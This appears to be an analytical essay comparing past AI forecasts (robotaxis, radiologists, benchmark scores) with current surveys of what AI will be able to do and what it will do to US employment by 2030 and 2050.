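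Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early, if one suburban service is enough to fulfil it, and the other forecasts were completely wrong. By 2022 the industry had spent around $100 billion on self-driving cars. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture that year, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on them.

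Then the service grew quickly. In *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, Oh reports that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months. Growth has since slowed. In early November Waymo was still giving "more than 500,000" trips a week, with about 4,000 vehicles, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. Nearly half of the miles the cars drove between July and September were without a passenger.

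If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, the Waymo fleet does the work of roughly 6,000 drivers. The United States has around two million heavy-truck drivers alone. The fleet also needs some human support, since a remote team helped a stopped car about four times in every hundred rides in California.

The cars' average safety record is good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures of 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But in November California banned Waymo from its freeways. Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic the next day (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled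 nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same problem with construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It has now suspended freeway service in other states too.

Forecasters in the 2010s first misjudged the capability of self-driving cars. A car without a driver has to cope with roadworks, floods, stopped school buses and power cuts, and each of these needed further work even after cars could handle ordinary traffic and looked nearly finished. Adoption also lagged. Six years after its Phoenix service opened, Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and adding each one takes vehicles, depots, testing and permits. Tesla is much further behind its own forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab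 one day after its launch in Austin.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton allowed ten years at most, which means by 2026.

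In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton knew a great deal about whether software would learn to read images, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists depended on many things outside his field.

Hinton's advice turned out badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and employers still can't fill their vacancies. In 2025 training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so pay rose by roughly a tenth in real terms. A later survey found average pay of $571,000. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage would be far worse, because training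 a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school.

The prediction about reading images was too early but less wrong. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models could detect only a single finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them. Their accuracy also fell by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers tried them on scans from other hospitals.

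In 1998 American regulators approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay extra for its use. By 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. This is a good reason not to treat adoption figures as proof of capability.

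By late 2026 AI had come much closer to Hinton's claim. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes models that draft a report on the whole scan and make serious errors no more often than radiologists do in their own reports. This is the company's press release about its own internal study, so it needs independent confirmation. Radiologists using the models also worked 27% to 31% more efficiently, but they still check and sign every report. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

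Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That seems about right for his claim about what AI would be able to do, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

How long radiologists' jobs stay safe from automation depends partly on how much of their time they spend reading scans. A 2012 study put this share at 36%. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averages that study's observations with those from a second study, counts procedures as well as reading, and gets 67%. He estimates that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, but expects growth in imaging to more than offset the reduction.

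That expectation is optimistic. If AI removes a third of the hours per scan, the number of scans has to grow by 49% in five years to keep total hours level. The number of CT and similar scans nearly doubled in the last decade, which is growth of at most 41% every five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports slower growth in caseloads, of 25% between 2018 and early 2025. At that rate, the hours needed would fall by about a fifth over five years. The present shortage would absorb some of the fall, and Langlotz thinks his estimate of AI's effect is somewhat high.

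Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine: they looked like the easiest skilled workers to replace, so their survival should reassure everyone else. But few workers have as much protection. A hospital can't lawfully bill Medicare for a scan that no doctor has read, while a shop can replace its customer support staff whenever it likes. Some employers also want the rules changed. Radiology Business (2026) reports that the head of New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the country, is ready to replace radiologists with AI. Radiologists' survival through ten years of narrow software is also little evidence of how more general models will affect jobs.

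Khosla made a similar forecast in 2019, when he said that radiologists still practising in 2029 would be "causing deaths".

### When forecasters expected too little

In recent years, by contrast, forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems, by June 2022, but the best model solved 50%.

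In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Four of its questions were about AI benchmarks and could be scored by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and the AI experts 24.6%. Both groups did worst on the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and the experts 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Four questions is a small sample, and all of them depended on the same advances in language models, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

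The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The 352 who answered the first survey gave a median date of 2026 for an AI that could write a good high-school essay. GPT-4 could do so in 2023, and arguably ChatGPT could in 2022. They predicted 2024 for translation, which was about right. They were far too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by around 2022. Robots still often fail at much simpler two-armed tasks.

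Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the experts' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Such a large shift in one year suggests that their forecasts were never very firm, and they could now be overcorrecting.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, is known for saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If that rule were reliable, the long-range forecasts below would have predicted too little change and the short-range ones too much.

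| Forecast | Years ahead | Change the forecaster expected |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, income | 100 | about right |
| Keynes, working hours | 100 | too much |
| Simon, any human work | 20 | too much |
| AI researchers in 2016, school essays | 10 | too little |
| Hinton, reading scans | 5 to 10 | too much at five years, close at ten |
| Car and technology firms, self-driving | 1 to 5 | too much |
| Superforecasters in 2022, Olympiad gold | 3 | too little |
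| Steinhardt's forecasters, MATH | 1 | too little |

The self-driving and radiology forecasts fit the short-run half of Amara's saying. The benchmark forecasts, which are among the shortest, contradict it. The long-run half predicts underestimates, but none of the longest forecasts here shows one. One could argue that Amara meant effects on society rather than test scores, and electricity does fit his saying, since it changed factories little for decades and then a great deal. But he never said where the short run ends, so a reader can make almost any history fit by choosing the dividing year afterwards.

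A forecast's subject explains its error better than its length does. Since about 2020, people have underestimated how well software would do on tasks with clear right answers and overestimated how soon machines would take over whole jobs, especially physical ones. This pattern is recent. Chess has clear rules, but Simon's forecast about it was still 29 years too early. For 2030, the pattern suggests more caution about the claim of adoption than about what AI will be able to do in desk work.

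### Armstrong and Sotala, and the forecasts nobody remembers

Judging how accurate AI forecasts usually are takes more than a few well-known cases. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions were much like ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such forecasts contain little real expertise.

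Repeated forecasts of "about twenty years" are suspicious, because that is soon enough to matter but far enough away that forecasters are unlikely to be embarrassed if they are wrong. Simon's forecast of twenty years fits this pattern, as does the 25 years Khosla gave in 2023. Khosla's current forecast of 2030 does not, because it can be checked fairly soon.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later corrected the data and found that groups of forecasters did differ, with people who worked specifically on human-level AI giving earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more, or optimists may choose the field. The collection also has a selection problem, since someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to publish a date than someone who expects it in two centuries or has no idea.

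The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A forecast for 2050 could not yet be counted as wrong. Any such collection of failures therefore includes only forecasts with early dates, which makes forecasters as a group look more hasty than they were.

Famous failures are also over-represented because bold, wrong forecasts attract more coverage than correct but unsurprising ones, such as a forecast that computers would get cheaper. Hinton's remark about radiologists, for example, prompts new articles every year or so. A list of forecasts written down in advance is a better sample. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel score the whole list in 2002. It judged fewer than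 half of the forecasts correct overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications, where falling costs had given Kahn and Wiener a steady trend to extend.

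## What forecasters expect by 2030 and why they disagree

The most useful current forecasts are those that can be scored later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected many such forecasts about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the answers are numbers that can be checked against official statistics, such as economic growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one).

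### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest match to what happens. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it for that work.

With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, it completes almost all five-day programming jobs, robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It beats every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

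The economists gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. That scenario is close to what Khosla predicts for 2030, so the economists on average gave a forecast like his about a one-in-seven chance.

Their economic forecasts are much less dramatic than their forecasts of AI.

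| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

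### Why participation stays near 61%

Labour force participation in the United States has been falling for two decades, mostly because the population is ageing. The median economist expects a rate of 61.5% at the beginning of 2030 if AI progress is slow, so AI accounts for only about half a point of the decline in the overall forecast, or 1.4 million of about 270 million adults. Rapid progress would make participation 2.2 points lower than slow progress would, a difference of about 6 million people. That is somewhat less than the drop in the first two months of the pandemic, though it would last longer.

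In the written reasons summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists mostly point out that past technologies such as electricity took time to spread, and that power stations and data centres take time to build. They also expect trade wars and falling immigration to offset some of the gains from AI.

The survey's dates also leave little time for an effect to appear. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the participation forecast is for the beginning of that year. An economist could expect AI to surpass people at most tasks in the autumn of 2030 and still reasonably forecast almost no change in participation in January 2030.

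By 2050, rapid AI would have had about twenty years to spread, so delay can't explain the forecasts for that year. The median economist still expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force in the rapid scenario, compared with 59.2% in the slow one. The gap is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. So economists expect most displaced people to find other work. In the rapid scenario, they expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while skilled trades and industrial jobs shrink from 13% to 8%. But they are far from sure about participation, and their combined forecasts give about a one in seven chance that it falls below 45%.

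Official projections show even less change. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, projects that labor force participation will average 62.4% from 2025 to 2029 and be about 62% in the late 2040s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that total US employment would grow by 3.1%, or 5.2 million jobs, between 2024 and 2034. Its method generally assumes that new technology will affect jobs as gradually as it has in the past. These projections show what would happen if AI affected jobs as earlier technologies did, so they can't be used to judge whether it will.

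### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed published forecasts in October 2025 and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, a sceptic who came to expect AI to do most work soon would forecast much the same economy as an optimist.

Karger and colleagues could test this because each economist had given both the probability of rapid progress and the economic outcome if it happened. They divided the variance of the economists' forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, into four parts. The shares for participation in 2030 are as follows.

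| Source of the variance | Which scenario happens | Participation within a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 3.0% | 85.2% |
| Disagreement between economists | 0.2% | 11.6% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Contrary to Cunningham, about 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what would happen in a given scenario, and only 2% is about which scenario will occur.

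Some arithmetic makes the result easier to believe. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Rapid progress lowers the median participation forecast by less than two points compared with the other scenarios, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% lowers expected participation by only about 0.2 points. The economists' participation forecasts differed by far more than that when all were asked to assume rapid progress, with the middle half ranging from 56.4% to 61.0%.

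Some of that difference may still come from different views of AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may imagine AI that barely meets the scenario's definition and another something far more capable. Respondents could also make different assumptions about robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count both differences as disagreement about economics, but they think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They also concede that their sample may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress.

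A second survey supports their conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a shorter version of the same questions. Compared with the median in the main survey, the panel's median economist gave rapid progress twice the chance (20%) but forecast slightly higher participation in 2030 (61.4%). Computer scientists on the panel expected rapid progress to have a much larger effect than the economists did. They forecast participation of 57.4% in that scenario, and a quarter of them forecast 45% or less.

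The best new evidence for Cunningham's view is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the answers of US adults and the company's own staff. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, all surveyed in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public therefore seem to hold similar views about economics but very different views about AI.

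The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of people. Cunningham's explanation fits the gap between AI companies and everyone else fairly well, while Karger and colleagues' explanation is better for the gaps among economists.

Anthropic's data also pose a problem for Cunningham. The company used an economic model to calculate what people's answers about AI implied for growth in 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the median was 5.4% a year for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic staff. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4%, and only 3.5% if AI advanced rapidly. The samples and questions differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large. The gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how people turn beliefs about AI into growth forecasts,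 and that the public does this as cautiously as economists do.

### Dates for machines that can do everything

In its surveys on full automation, AI Impacts asks some AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. It asks others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about capability. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task.

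The survey answers are in the opposite order. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest figures, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042, and every occupation by 2098. The survey team doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart, though they think the wording explains some of the gap. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests a computer can take, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges.

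Both dates have moved closer. The date for every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by the end of 2030. For every occupation, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which puts the chance by 2030 below 10%. The two forecasts are therefore much closer for 2030 than the 69 years between their 50% dates suggest. Both understate the chance that AI could do most work by 2030, because a machine that can do 80% of tasks may need decades to learn the rest.

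AI Impacts also asks the question in two forms. Some participants name the year by which an event has a given probability, and others give the probability that it will happen by a given year. The second form has tended to produce later dates, so it is unwise to read much into a difference of a few years between two surveys.

Forecasts depend even more on how they define the AI in question. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a stricter standard, which requires AI to do better work than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the panel's June 2026 update, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would meet this standard before 2100 and,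 if it does, expected that to happen in 2050.

A looser definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought it would exist by late 2031. But 52% also said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of the researchers must expect one soon. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

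The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives one of the earliest dates. Its November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. This would make capable AI by 2030 much more likely, but employers would still have only about three years to hand over the work to AI.

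### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of job losses from AI. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030.

Others have overstated the warning. Lehman (2026), in *Why AI (Probably) Won't Take Your Job*, presents it as a prediction that AI "will take half of all white-collar jobs", which drops both "could" and "entry-level". But Amodei has repeated the general idea. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* reports that he called AI a "general labour substitute" in January 2026, and by June was arguing for a universal basic income and wage insurance.

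The strongest evidence against an early arrival comes from his own company. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, pointed out that unemployment had been 4.2% in June and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. He also found that unemployment had not worsened in the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks, relative to occupations less exposed to AI. By September the national rate was about 4.1%, according to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

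In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) treats this as a refutation. IBTimes UK is more careful and notes that McCrory's data show only that mass unemployment has not arrived yet. Most of the period covered by Amodei's forecast is still ahead. But McCrory also wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. If he is right, the rate would have to climb from around 4% to at least 10% in less than three years for Amodei's forecast to come true. This is possible, since unemployment rose by five points in under two years after 2007, but it would take something like the worst recession since the 1930s.

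The part of the warning about entry-level jobs has held up better. The payroll studies show that employment of young workers has fallen in exposed occupations, though by far less than half, and AI may not be the main cause. NDTV reports that Anthropic itself now hires a much smaller share of junior technical staff.

### Like with like

The table sorts these forecasts by the claim each one dates. "Displacement" here includes any forecast of how many people will have work.

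| Forecaster | Claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla | capability | AI can do 80% of jobs by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | capability | intelligence explosion in 2027 |
| Anthropic staff, in Sacher and colleagues | capability | AI can do 75% of their own work by 2030 |
| US workers, in Sacher and colleagues | capability | AI can do 28% of their own work by 2030 |
| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | capability | 14% chance of rapid scenario by 2030 |
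| Economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | capability | 20% chance of rapid scenario by 2030 |
| Metaculus | capability | first general AI system in 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | capability | even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | capability | even chance by 2098 |
| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | adoption | AI assists 10% of working hours in 2030 |
| Erdil | adoption | full automation of remote work in the mid-2040s |
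| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | displacement | participation of 61% in 2030 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | displacement | 3.1% more jobs in 2034 than in 2024 |
| Amodei | displacement | unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by 2030 |

Khosla's 80% is a forecast about capability and the economists' 61% is about displacement, so the two don't conflict. Khosla's forecast is more directly comparable to the 14% probability the economists give the rapid scenario. Some of the gap between those two comes from physical work, since the rapid scenario requires robots that nobody has come close to building. The economists might well give a higher probability for office work alone.

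Forecasts of displacement also differ less when they use the same measure. About 59% of US adults have a job today. The economists' median forecasts for participation and unemployment imply about 58% in 2030, or 56% with rapid AI. If participation were 61% and unemployment rose to Amodei's lower figure of 10%, the share would be 55%, about one point below the economists' figure for rapid AI. At his upper figure of 20%, it would be 49%. Even on the same measure, that is seven points below the economists' figure for rapid AI, a difference of about 19 million people.

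Very few forecasts address the adoption claim, even though broad automation depends on it. The closest is the economists' forecast that generative AI will assist 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly. Most of those hours would still need a person, so even the higher figure falls far short of machines doing half of all work.

People who use AI every day seem to distinguish between these claims. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* describes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time. Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do three-quarters of their work by 2030, but 95% of them expect the company to employ more people within a year.

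### How far to trust the forecasters

Anthropic gains if customers and investors believe its product will soon do most office work. Its employees also see unreleased models, so they are better informed than most about what AI will be able to do. Their own jobs are a poor guide to other people's, because AI has improved fastest in software and research. Amodei's warning about unemployment is harder to dismiss as advertising, since it gives governments a reason to tax and regulate his company.

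Economists have less to gain from any particular answer, but the survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. The forecasts for individual occupations fit this explanation. Economists mostly expected industrial jobs to shrink by 2030, as they have for decades, and were about evenly split on office jobs. Their forecasts were unrelated to a standard measure of exposure to AI.

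The economists may also be underestimating adoption. The survey put generative AI's share of working hours at 3.35% in 2024, and Bick and colleagues estimated 5.7% in August 2025. If the two estimates are comparable and the share keeps rising at that pace, it will pass 10%, the economists' forecast for 2030, during 2027.

The low response rate is a further weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 121 of those were kept. Only two of the economists came from the group of famous names the researchers had hoped to include. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for the economists' experience and region, but they couldn't correct for an unusual interest in AI, which people who spend eight hours on such a survey probably have. The separately recruited panel gave similar economic forecasts, which is somewhat reassuring. Portfolio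 reports a 10% response rate for the AI Impacts survey. That survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

Opinion has also moved since these surveys. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) cites a New York Times report that economists who had doubted AI's effect on jobs were starting to take it seriously. NDTV reported that the share of the US public expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August 2026 to 44% in September.

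The survey of economists ended in February, just before METR found that a model could complete about half of its 16-hour tasks. The slow scenario now looks almost out of date for programming, though not for robots that unload dishwashers. If the economists ruled out that scenario and divided its 38.6% probability proportionally between the other two, moderate progress would have a 77% chance and rapid progress 23%. Based on their forecasts for each scenario, they would then expect participation in 2030 to be 60.4% instead of 60.8%. Evidence of faster AI progress would therefore barely change their 2030 forecast unless they also revised their views on how capable AI affects employment.
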